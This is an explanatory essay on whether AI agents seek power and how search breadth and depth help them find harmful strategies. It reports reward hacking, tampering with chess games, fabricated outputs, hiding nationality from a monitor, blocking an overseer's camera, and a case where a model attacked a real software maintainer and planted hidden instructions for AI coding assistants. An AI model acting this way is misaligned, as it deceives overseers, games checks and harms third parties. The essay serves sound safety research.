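An impatient agent has almost no tendency to avoid shutdown unless the extra options are close. Search depth has an even sharper effect. A planner that looks no further than the end of the corridor and puts no value on what lies beyond prefers walking on exactly half the time, whatever its discount factor. In this example, looking further ahead creates the tendency to avoid shutdown. But the example assumes random goals and doesn't show what goals trained agents have.

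### The best option may be hard to find

The theorems concern optimal policies, so they assume the agent has found the best actions. Turner and colleagues give an example in which it hasn't. Going left leads to two end states, and about half of the available actions lead to each. Going right leads to three end states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of 10^(10^10). An ideal agent has more power on the right, but an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find those two actions, so in practice it has more choice on the left.

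Turner and colleagues therefore also define power relative to the best policy an agent knows. If rewards are again drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's power at the start is 0.50 while it acts at random. It rises to 0.75 once the agent can reach three of the five end states, and to 0.83 once it can reach all five. An agent with limited search may seek less power than an ideal one, or seek it in a different place.

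Even an ideal agent doesn't always seek power. In another of their examples, going north keeps three end states open, while going northeast keeps only two. Going north gives more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but northeast is the better choice for two-thirds of reward functions because going north is an unnecessary detour.

Turner and colleagues caution that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the whole situation. They say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

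Turner and Tadepalli later replaced the assumption of optimality with a weaker one, that the decision procedure is retargetable. Suppose that whenever a setting of the procedure, such as its goal, makes it choose death over fruit, we can rearrange that setting in n different ways that each make it choose fruit. If no two of these settings lead to the same rearranged setting, then at least n times as many settings favour fruit as favour death. Choosing the outcome with the highest reward and choosing at random are both retargetable, but always choosing death regardless of the setting is not.

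This extension covers many more kinds of agent, but we can learn less from it about lookahead. An agent that picks outcomes at random will usually survive in Pac-Man without any strategy, because two of the three outcomes are fruit. A planner with limited lookahead may also fail the condition. If it never examines the states beyond step three, changing their rewards can't change its choice, and so can't retarget it towards the options those states offer.

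Turner and Tadepalli apply the condition to training as a whole, treating the reward function as the setting and the trained network as the result. They speculate that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable and so more likely to produce power-seeking. They also warn that although reward changes a network during training, the network may not pursue reward afterwards.

### Power as a wider range of futures

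In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds these theorems too narrow, partly because they assume that an agent adds up discounted rewards over time. In his model, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

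Tarsney asks what an agent with a randomly chosen goal would do. He assumes that every goal is possible, that each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Such an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers all the same lotteries over outcomes and some more. If a position improves the agent's odds whatever its goal, the agent is almost certain to choose that position and will accept some risk to get it.

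Survival roughly fits this account. An agent that survives can choose to do nothing, so it still has the lottery it would have had by dying, along with others. Free information fits too, because the agent can ignore it. Money and computing power fit less well, since they may not help with every goal.

Real choices usually open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict every choice of this kind. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. With option A, the agent can rule out any one outcome and make the other nine equally likely. With option B, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 25% and leave the rest at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster is certain to avoid it with A and has a 92% chance with B. An agent that wants one particular outcome has an 11% chance of getting it with A and a 25% chance with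 B. We can't say which option a random agent would prefer without knowing which kind of goal is more common.

Tarsney therefore thinks the result predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. For most goals, such power is better than a weak position, unless the alternative is already very good or the drawbacks of trying are very large. If future AI agents live in a world of many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things they want, he expects the result to predict relatively little about their behaviour.

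His agent also compares whole trees, down to the final outcomes, and does not discount outcomes for delay. Like Turner and colleagues' theorem, his result describes which choices are best once the search is complete.

### Is this enough to expect a catastrophe?

Thorstad argues that power-seeking would cause a catastrophe only if agents pursued power far enough to disempower humanity for good. The informal case that they would do so starts from misalignment, meaning that an AI has goals people wouldn't want it to have. Thorstad replies that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if the AI hardly minds disempowering humanity, or cares so much about something else that this outweighs any harm.

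Supporters of the informal case point to systems that learned the wrong goal, such as an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys but collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such examples depend on the systems being very simple. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

An answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, had already answered a similar argument by saying that an AI may know what people want and still not do it. The GPT-4o exchange counts against the crudest versions of the informal case, because it shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but it doesn't show how the model would rank plans while pursuing a goal of its own.

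Thorstad's case against the theorem of Turner and colleagues is stronger. He points out that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seizing control. An agent that wants to save whales will try to put itself in a good position to do so, and this counts as seeking power in the theorem's sense.

He also describes a problem called Dreamland, in which a large network of harmless states replaces the shutdown state. The agent counts sheep there forever and can never leave. If the network is big enough, the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favour entering it, which would make the danger easy to avoid. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, we can no longer rely on counting states to argue that agents will avoid shutdown.

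Tarsney's work suggests an answer to this, although Thorstad doesn't discuss it. If an agent outside Dreamland can always enter later, it has every option that Dreamland offers and more. Staying outside is then at least as good as entering for every possible goal, and showing this requires no counting. The answer fails if waiting makes the agent worse off, or if the agent's choice is permanent, as it is in Thorstad's version.

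Thorstad's last objection is that an agent's goals are not a random rearrangement of the possible ones. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would favour harm. That doesn't make him likely to harm her, because his values came from his upbringing and were not assigned at random. He expects that a superintelligent AI wouldn't have random values either, if it has learned about morality from reasonable, if imperfect, training data.

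Tarsney concedes much of this. He says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI agents will be anything close to random, and he is unsure whether alignment will prove difficult. He adds that an agent might be averse to power, as Thorstad is to robbing banks, but that if we know nothing about its goals, an attraction to power is just as likely. He also thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad would presumably answer that we do know something about the goals, because developers choose the training. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good reward functions, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

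The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The theorems show that if training leaves an agent's goals largely to chance, and the agent searches well, power-seeking will often be its best choice. Thorstad is right that they give no reason to believe training leaves goals largely to chance, but his confidence that it will produce decent values rests on limited evidence about much weaker systems.

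### Takeover has to be among the plans

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose version of the argument Thorstad criticises, has listed conditions that an AI must meet before it would rationally try to take over the world. It must be able to search over plans and compare their outcomes, and this planning must drive its behaviour. An AI can meet the first condition without the second, as the language models playing four-in-a-row did when they wrote out lines of play but mostly chose moves by their immediate result. The AI must also stick to its plan, and it must care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and bring about what it wants.

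Above all, the AI's search has to include a plan for taking over, and there are two reasons it might not. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone who goes to fetch coffee doesn't consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if it came up. In another, a person with no conscience could profitably rob an elderly neighbour but never thinks of it. The first person would stay safe with a broader search because of what they want, but a better search would make the second dangerous.

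Turner's thesis does not make this distinction. Turner argues that a superhuman AI would prepare for people to switch it off, since any human can think of preparing for that and the AI is smarter. This is plausible for an AI that is better than people at everything. It is less certain for one with uneven abilities, because strong planners can miss options that weaker ones see. Chess experts, for example, can overlook short solutions when a familiar one is available.

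An AI that thinks of a takeover plan will choose it only if it prefers that plan to its best harmless one. In comparing the two, Carlsmith considers how much the AI likes its best harmless option, how much it would gain from a successful takeover, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how likely the takeover is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

Suppose an AI values its best harmless plan at 80, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. Attempting a takeover is the better choice only if the chance of success is above 80%. If the AI also subtracts 10 points for the deception involved, the chance must be above 90%. With that same penalty, an AI content enough with its harmless plan to value it at 95 would have no reason to attempt a takeover even if success were certain.

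Looking further ahead can raise or lower these quantities, since it may reveal benefits of power that a short search would miss, but also ways to fail. Carlsmith observes that the classic argument avoids this problem by assuming an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and by many routes, at least one of which involves nothing it objects to doing. This assumption is close to Tarsney's condition that near-absolute power must be within reach.

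### Do hard tasks require dangerous plans?

Some researchers think that any planner able to do very difficult work will have to search among dangerous plans. The argument appears in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue with the researcher John Wentworth that Raemon (2022) published on the forum LessWrong. Suppose we ask an AI only to suggest a plan for curing cancer and rank every possible plan by how likely it is to work. According to the dialogue, most plans that might work involve acquiring resources. Wentworth attributes the danger to the "raw difficulty of the search", not to the AI that carries out the plan. A hard goal needs a powerful plan, and it is difficult to specify a search that finds powerful plans but excludes disastrous ones.

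In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a grandmaster at chess to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess. Ngo guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, then still an open problem. He accepted that it might work for taking over the galaxy, and asked what makes curing cancer more like that than like chess.

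The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that chess programs are safe because people can describe the whole game and restrict the search to legal moves. If we told a general AI to become the best at chess, it might look for resources or try to get rid of its opponents. Another commenter, Garrett Baker, added that we can say exactly what the goal is in chess, but not for an AI that reasons about the whole world.

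Ngo agreed that a very capable general agent would be dangerous with almost any task, but he was asking about the first AI able to do a particular useful task. Such an AI might be much better at science than at taking over the world. Human abilities are uneven too, since humans came to dominate the planet without having solved the Riemann hypothesis.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a different reason to expect trouble. He argued that the world is too unpredictable to write out a full plan in advance. Even in chess, a plan that covered every reply would soon have too many branches to write down. A practical plan for biological research would therefore have to include some way of reasoning about each result as it comes in, and the plan's safety would depend on that reasoning. Soares accepted that some plans can be simplified without a full reasoner.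 He had not found one that would change humanity's position on AI risk, but he encouraged others to look.

MIRI later published a longer version of the case, *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), which argues that an AI capable of hard tasks must choose its actions at least roughly by their consequences. A companion post, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, applies this to new scientific research, which would take people years. It argues that an AI doing such research would have many chances to take irreversible and catastrophic actions, even if it were not superintelligent or perfectly goal-directed.

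Deep search is not dangerous in itself. A chess program can look many moves ahead and never consider bribing its opponent, because it considers only chess moves. But we can learn little from this about an agent that can write programs, send messages and spend money, since nobody can list that agent's possible actions in advance. The argument from hard tasks is also incomplete, because even if most plans that would work are dangerous, an agent may find a safe one first, or reject the dangerous ones it finds.

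In office-task experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents took shortcuts much more often once the official route stopped working. This is a little evidence for the idea that dangerous plans become more attractive as safe ones fail. But the agents still took no shortcuts in most runs, and the tasks were far easier than curing cancer.

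## Which search profiles are likely to find a harmful strategy?

A simple model predicts that a wide search is better at finding unusual shortcuts, and a deep search is better at finding strategies that need long preparation. It also predicts that a search that widens only in a few places can find both, with far less computation than one that is wide and deep everywhere. Experiments support these predictions only partly. In recent tests, most language models examined the harmful strategy, and the models differed mainly in whether they then carried it out.

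### How well hidden is a strategy?

The model is an illustration with invented numbers. It describes a strategy by k, the number of steps before its payoff becomes visible, and r, a measure of how unusual it is. At each step the planner ranks its possible actions from most to least obvious, and r is the rank of the strategy's least obvious step. A uniform search that considers b actions at every step and looks d steps ahead finds the strategy only if d is at least k and b is at least r.

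The office agent whose team has too small a budget could move another team's credits without approval. If this is the 40th action it would think of, and the benefit shows one obvious step later, this shortcut has k = 2 and r = 40. The agent could also offer to tidy up the approval system, gain access to it for that purpose, and approve its own requests weeks later. If the preparation takes ten steps, and each is one of the first two things the agent would think of at the time, this slower strategy has k = 10 and r = 2.

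An agent that can examine 4,096 lines could consider 64 actions at each of two steps (64²), eight at each of four steps (8⁴) or two at each of twelve steps (2¹²). The two-step search finds only the shortcut, the twelve-step search finds only the preparation, and the four-step search finds neither. But the four-step search is the only one that would find a four-step strategy whose least obvious step ranks sixth.

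A uniform search needs at least rᵏ lines to find a strategy with k steps, where r is the rank of its lowest-ranked step, so a long strategy is hard to find if even one step is slightly unusual. If the lowest-ranked step of a ten-step strategy ranked third instead of second, the search would need at least 3¹⁰ = 59,049 lines instead of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For a two-step strategy, the same change raises the minimum only from four to nine.

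A single uniform search would have to consider 40 actions at each of ten steps, or about 10¹⁶ lines, to find both the shortcut and the preparation. Running the wide search and then the deep one takes only 8,192 lines.

### Searching widely in one place

Two separate searches still miss a third kind of strategy, a long preparation with one unusual step. Suppose nine of the ten steps are ordinary, but the other requires the agent to forge a colleague's sign-off, which ranks 40th. The wide search stops too early to find this strategy, and the deep search is too narrow to include the forgery.

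A search can find it by allowing one exception per line. It follows the two most obvious actions at every step, except that at any one step of a line it may try any of the top 40. The number of lines is:

2¹⁰ + 10 × 38 × 2⁹ = 195,584

The first term is the number of lines with no exceptions. The second is the number with exactly one exception, which can come at any of the ten steps and use any of the 38 actions ranked third to 40th.

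| Search | Lines | Shortcut | Preparation | Preparation with one unusual step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 actions for 2 steps | 4,096 | Found | Missed | Missed |
| 8 actions for 4 steps | 4,096 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 2 actions for 12 steps | 4,096 | Missed | Found | Missed |
| 64 for 2 steps, then 2 for 12 steps | 8,192 | Found | Found | Missed |
| 40 at the first step, 2 at each of the next nine | 20,480 | Found | Found | Found if the unusual step comes first |
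| 2 at each of ten steps, with one exception up to 40 | 195,584 | Found | Found | Found |
| 40 actions for 10 steps | about 10¹⁶ | Found | Found | Found |

The search with one exception considers roughly 200,000 sequences over ten steps, equivalent to only 3.4 actions per step (3.4¹⁰ ≈ 200,000). An overseer who knew only this average might wrongly conclude that the agent could not reach an action ranked 40th. Shannon's selective chess program and best-first search also spread their effort unevenly.

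Which profile is most dangerous overall depends on how many harmful strategies are short and unusual and how many are long and ordinary. Nobody knows these numbers, so the model cannot be used to rank the profiles. A better search also finds more harmless strategies, which compete with the harmful ones.

### What makes a strategy easier to find

Both k and r depend on the agent as well as the strategy. If the agent's evaluation function assigns some value to system access, the preparation looks good once the agent has access, perhaps at step four. That lowers k from 10 to 4, so searching 16 lines is enough to find the strategy. If access helps with most goals, as the theorems on power-seeking suggest, a well-trained evaluation function may well come to assign it value. People often prune lines after early losses, which can make the strategy harder to find.

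An action's rank depends on what the agent has learned. Moving the credits might rank 40th for an agent that has never done anything similar, and second for one that was rewarded for similar transfers in training. The second agent would find the shortcut by searching four lines.

If an agent replans after each action, k is the length of the longest stretch without visible progress, which may be much shorter than the whole strategy. A short search reliably misses only the strategies with a long unrewarding stretch, such as spending weeks on the approval system before gaining anything from it.

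### Shortening the horizon in training

The best evidence on depth comes from *MONA*, in which researchers at Google DeepMind shortened the horizon over which they trained AI agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to earn the highest total reward over a whole episode, so a reward at the end strengthens the early actions that led to it. The team's method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, breaks that link. An overseer predicts how useful each action will be later on, and training adjusts the agent to maximise only:

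reward for this action + overseer's approval of this action

An agent trained this way can still learn to do things that help much later, as long as the overseer can see why they are useful. The team compared the method with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An automatic judge checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that a bad program could pass. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better programs.

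In the second environment, a language model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The team built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone instead. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the team changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it described the same finances as needing careful consideration. The monitor almost never detected this. When the team swapped nationalities in the test data, this model's decisions became much worse, while those of the model trained with MONA did not change.

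The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gains 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so the agent is supposed to deliver only one. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then deliver two others. If the intended route took five steps and the one that blocks the camera took fifteen, they would yield 0.95 and 1.85 points. A planner with a long enough horizon would therefore block the camera, while one that looked ahead only as far as the first delivery would have no reason to.

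The agent became more likely to block the camera as its horizon lengthened. A horizon of one step was enough for it to do the task properly when the overseer's approval was accurate. With noisy approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but there was still a range of horizons at which it did the task well without cheating.

Camera Dropbox also provides the clearest figures. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that a neural network with ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath took these numbers from result files the DeepMind team released, so they confirm what the team found but are not an independent replication.

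### How much does this show about depth?

Only Camera Dropbox varies the horizon over a range. The two language-model environments have two steps each, so they compare only horizons of one and two steps. They show that a two-step hack can disappear when training no longer credits the first action with the second reward.

In the main Camera Dropbox experiments, the agent was a program that worked out its best action by repeatedly backing up values. Doing this over M steps gives the same choice as an exhaustive search M steps deep, so the result applies to lookahead as well as to training. The result supports the part of the model that concerns k but hardly tests r, because an agent on a small grid has only a few possible moves at each step.

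A longer horizon does not always make an agent find the higher-reward strategy. In another of the DeepMind team's environments, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The agents could have earned more by agreeing in advance who would win each auction, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them this. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding a signal in the opening bid, but always went back to bidding up to their limits. The team blames the complicated training set-up, which is plausible.

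A longer horizon can lead to a worse result. The team constructed a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points in total, while one that looks two steps ahead scores −91 because it chooses the path that looks better over two steps and then takes a large loss on the third. A shorter horizon is not always safer, either. A short-sighted agent can start a long hack without planning it if the first step happens to earn an immediate reward.

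MONA works mainly by changing what training reinforces. In the programming environment, MONA agents also tried overly simple tests during training but did not learn to rely on them. In terms of the four stages between search and harm, the agents still generated the hack as a candidate, but its later reward did not count in favour of the first step.

That protection can fail when the approval is based on an action's results. In one version of the loan task, the team based its approval of each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made from it. The summaries again began to convey nationality through their tone, because this approval passed the later reward back to the first step. The team therefore recommends that overseers judge actions by whether they look sensible, not by their results.

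### What a short horizon costs

MONA should earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition, since it does not maximise total reward. The team illustrates what might be lost with move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who would have disapproved of the move could not have trained an agent to play it with MONA. The team does not recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes people can usually still detect and correct.

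The method also does not address single-step hacks. In the programming environment, for example, the model could write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. This hack does not depend on the first step, so shortening the horizon does not discourage it.

Heath tested whether a trained classifier could replace the overseer in Camera Dropbox. In his best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the poor performance to too little training. That also casts doubt on the finding that the agent never blocked the camera, because an agent that has barely learned to push boxes is unlikely to have learned to block a camera.

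### Training can do the searching

The horizon used in training is different from how far an agent looks ahead when it acts. The loan model did not need to reason that a gloomy summary would lead to a rejection. Training could have found the strategy by trying many slightly different summaries and reinforcing those that led to higher rewards. Training then acts as the search. Its breadth depends on what the model tries, and its depth depends on how far back training credits earlier actions for a later reward.

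One run of the loan experiment shows how much the first of these can matter. The team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a small reward. The model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. The team thinks the model already tended to avoid the subject, and that this limited what it tried during training.

An agent with little ability to look ahead can therefore carry out a long strategy that its training found. Limits on planning within a single forward pass don't prevent this, because the agent only has to repeat what it learned. Conversely, MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacks, but an agent trained this way might still plan far ahead when it acts. Similarly, language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. The DeepMind team accepts that a model with its own lasting goals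 might pursue hacks that its training never rewarded.

### Choosing the best of many

Developers often improve a language model's answers by generating several and keeping the one that a scoring program rates highest. Researchers call this best-of-N, where N is the number of answers. It is a convenient test of breadth because N is easy to change, but N is an imperfect measure of breadth because it counts complete answers, some of which may be nearly identical.

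A small calculation shows why the scorer matters. Suppose a model asked to repair a program produces an honest repair 30% of the time, a fake that passes the tests without fixing the program 1% of the time, and a failed attempt the other 69%. A flawed scorer ranks the fake above the honest repair, while a sound scorer ranks it below. Both rank failed attempts last.

| Answers generated | Honest repair chosen by flawed scorer | Fake chosen by flawed scorer | Fake chosen by sound scorer |
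|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 88% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | almost 0% |

With the flawed scorer, a single fake among N answers is enough to win, so the chance of choosing a fake is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, and a fake becomes likely to win as breadth increases. With the sound scorer, a fake wins only if there is no honest repair among the answers, so the same increase in breadth makes it almost certain to lose. Even the flawed scorer improves results at first, because honest repairs are much more common than fakes and tend to appear sooner. A developer who tested only ten answers would see a great improvement and might not expect a hundred to be worse.

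Experiments in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) showed the same rise and fall in the quality of the chosen answers as N increased, for several versions of ordinary best-of-N. The paper's premise is that scorers make their worst mistakes on answers unlike those they learned from. A wider search produces more such answers, and choosing the top score picks out those that the scorer overrates. With more pessimistic selection, quality kept improving as N grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large.

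Robots can run into the same problem. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. A separate program predicted how safe and how useful each candidate movement would be. As the number of candidates (N) grew, the system increasingly selected movements whose predicted scores were too high. Choosing at random among the candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped only modestly. Too much randomness wasted good information in the scores, and no single setting was best for both safety and usefulness under every kind of scoring error.

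These experiments are good evidence that breadth can make a flawed evaluation more harmful, but weaker evidence about harmful strategies in the usual sense, since many of the bad answers are just low-quality ones that scored highly. They also test only one round of choice, with no lookahead. The problem probably extends to deeper searches, because most search methods for language models, including tree search, aim to maximise a fixed score without allowing for errors in it, according to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). The tree search that chose a fake compiler in *SpecBench* is an example.

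### Cheating at chess

Some shortcuts lie outside the set of moves a planner is supposed to consider. In a 2025 study by the research group Palisade, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (specification gaming is another name for reward hacking), some language models tampered with a chess game they were losing. A planner that searches only chess moves would never find this option, however far ahead it looked, but a language model that can run commands on the computer could.

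In the model, tampering has a low k and, for a planner thinking only about chess, a very high r. The study did not measure which options the AI models considered, so we can't tell whether they found tampering through a broad search or already knew of it as a way to win. Its setting was also artificial. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that agents take shortcuts more often when the official route is closed. The tampering fits that finding, since a losing player has few good legal moves left.

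*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested a wider range of short exploits in eight settings. In one, a model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program that would check its work, noticed that the program checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of a nonexistent article. In another, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale.

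If such exploits are hard to find, models that reason for longer should find them more often. All six models with adjustable reasoning exploited the settings more at high effort than at low effort, but for three the error bars overlapped. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest exploitation rates with reasoning switched off. For those models, some exploits were probably the first strategy they produced, so a little reasoning could only add alternatives or objections.

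Training had a larger effect. The team compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason. Exploitation rose by 32% to 170%. Averaged across models, it rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Since the training included many coding problems, it may have moved coding exploits up the models' rankings, which would lower r. But the trained models were also better at completing complicated tasks, and may have been more willing to use an exploit they had already noticed. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

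Whether a model used an exploit also depended on its alternatives. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they could not complete, fabrication in the empty-file setting fell below 3% for every model except Grok, for which it fell to 7%. The instruction worked less well in the coding settings. Where it worked, the exploit was no harder to find than before, but the model now had an honest option that didn't count as failing.

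### Attacking someone the model knew was real

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistants that might read the project's pages. AISI (2026) found that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

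During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated person who was part of the exercise. If this was a sincere mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode in a simulation. Models on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted as many as 16 statements indicating, implicitly or explicitly, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

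When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed once about four statements had been added. When the team instead let it continue with the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 statements in place. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs after the team added a section to the summary telling it not to. Of the six other models in this comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people.

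The models could state the relevant fact when asked, so a lack of information can't explain these results. They failed when they scored the attack or chose between options. The chess network that found a winning line and played another move failed at a similar point, although it neglected information about a good move.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached the conclusions that would let it finish the task. For example, it often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. The team listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all the ones they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model in the test, including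 less capable ones, so weak reasoning alone does not explain the errors. The team has no direct evidence about the training that might have caused them.

### Does search explain such cases at all?

Incomplete search may explain part of this. In 43% to 89% of the runs where a model attacked, depending on the model, its reasoning never mentioned harm to real people or systems. In those runs, the model may have followed the branch that completed the task and never examined what would happen to the maintainer. If so, a direct question would make it look at a branch it had skipped. People make a similar omission when they prune unlikely outcomes.

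But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the remaining runs the models wrote about possible harm and attacked anyway. In the runs with an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 didn't have to work out for itself that it shouldn't. A test could separate the two causes by asking the model about the maintainer in the middle of the task and then letting it continue. If it stopped attacking, it had probably failed to consider the harm, and if it continued, it had probably given the harm too little weight.

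A second experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues shows where models differ. They built 100 simulated exercises, each starting with a summary of failed attempts to solve it by other means. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. For the other runs, it gives the main explanation found in the model's reasoning for not trying.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
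|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

All eight models frequently investigated an outside target, so they could all have thought of going through a third party. A difference in breadth at the first step therefore can't explain much of the gap between 60% and 0%. The attack probably didn't require deep lookahead either. It takes many steps, but for most of them an agent can see progress as soon as the step succeeds, such as when a new account works or the maintainer replies. An agent could therefore carry out the whole attack while looking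 only a few steps ahead.

Better search could raise the attack rate more for some of these models than for others. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have an attack rate of 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not see how to make an attack work. A better search might find a workable attack, and then little in its stated reasoning would stop it. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of scope or harmful, and finding an easier route would not change that. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that practical obstacles may partly explain why attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to the more capable Mythos 5.

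These comparisons depend on what the models wrote, which may not be what determined their actions. The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment, so their low rates may reflect caution because they thought they were being observed. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that the results it saw were fabricated, which makes its 32% rate hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of its runs, so suspicion of being tested probably had little effect on its 60% rate.

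## How could the search profile of a working agent be measured?

No single method can yet measure the whole search profile of an agent that fixes software or runs an office. Researchers could combine the methods they have used on games and puzzles, but they would first have to decide what counts as a step. They would also have to count the searching an agent does by trying things out, and the results it gets from other agents.

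### One job at two levels

In chess, players choose from a known list of legal moves, and one ply (a single move by one player) is much like another. A software agent can type almost any command, and its step may be a word, a tool call (such as opening a file or running a test) or a whole subtask.

Suppose an online shop charges some customers tax twice, and the owner asks an agent to fix it. The agent considers correcting the tax function or just changing the total on the checkout page. It writes that correcting the function will break the invoices, so it will then have to update the invoice code and rerun the tests. Then it opens the file that contains the tax function.

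| | Counted in subtasks | Counted in tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole job | 5 | 60 |
| Options considered for the next step | 2 | 1 |
| Steps the agent looked ahead | 3 | 1 |
| Tool calls covered by that lookahead | about 35 | 1 |

Both columns describe the same moment correctly. This agent would look myopic to an overseer who counted tool calls but not to one who counted subtasks. In a bigger job, three subtasks, such as moving a database, switching the website over and removing the old servers, could take hundreds of tool calls.

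The number of steps before a harmful strategy succeeds also depends on the unit. Ten tool calls that get an agent into an approval system may be a single subtask, "get access". An agent that looks three subtasks ahead may therefore be able to plan a strategy that takes ten tool calls, so its lookahead and the strategy's length should be compared in the same unit. Subtasks are the better unit for judging which strategies an agent might aim for, because it can aim for access before it knows how to get it. Lookahead counted in tool calls shows how much of the plan the agent has worked out.

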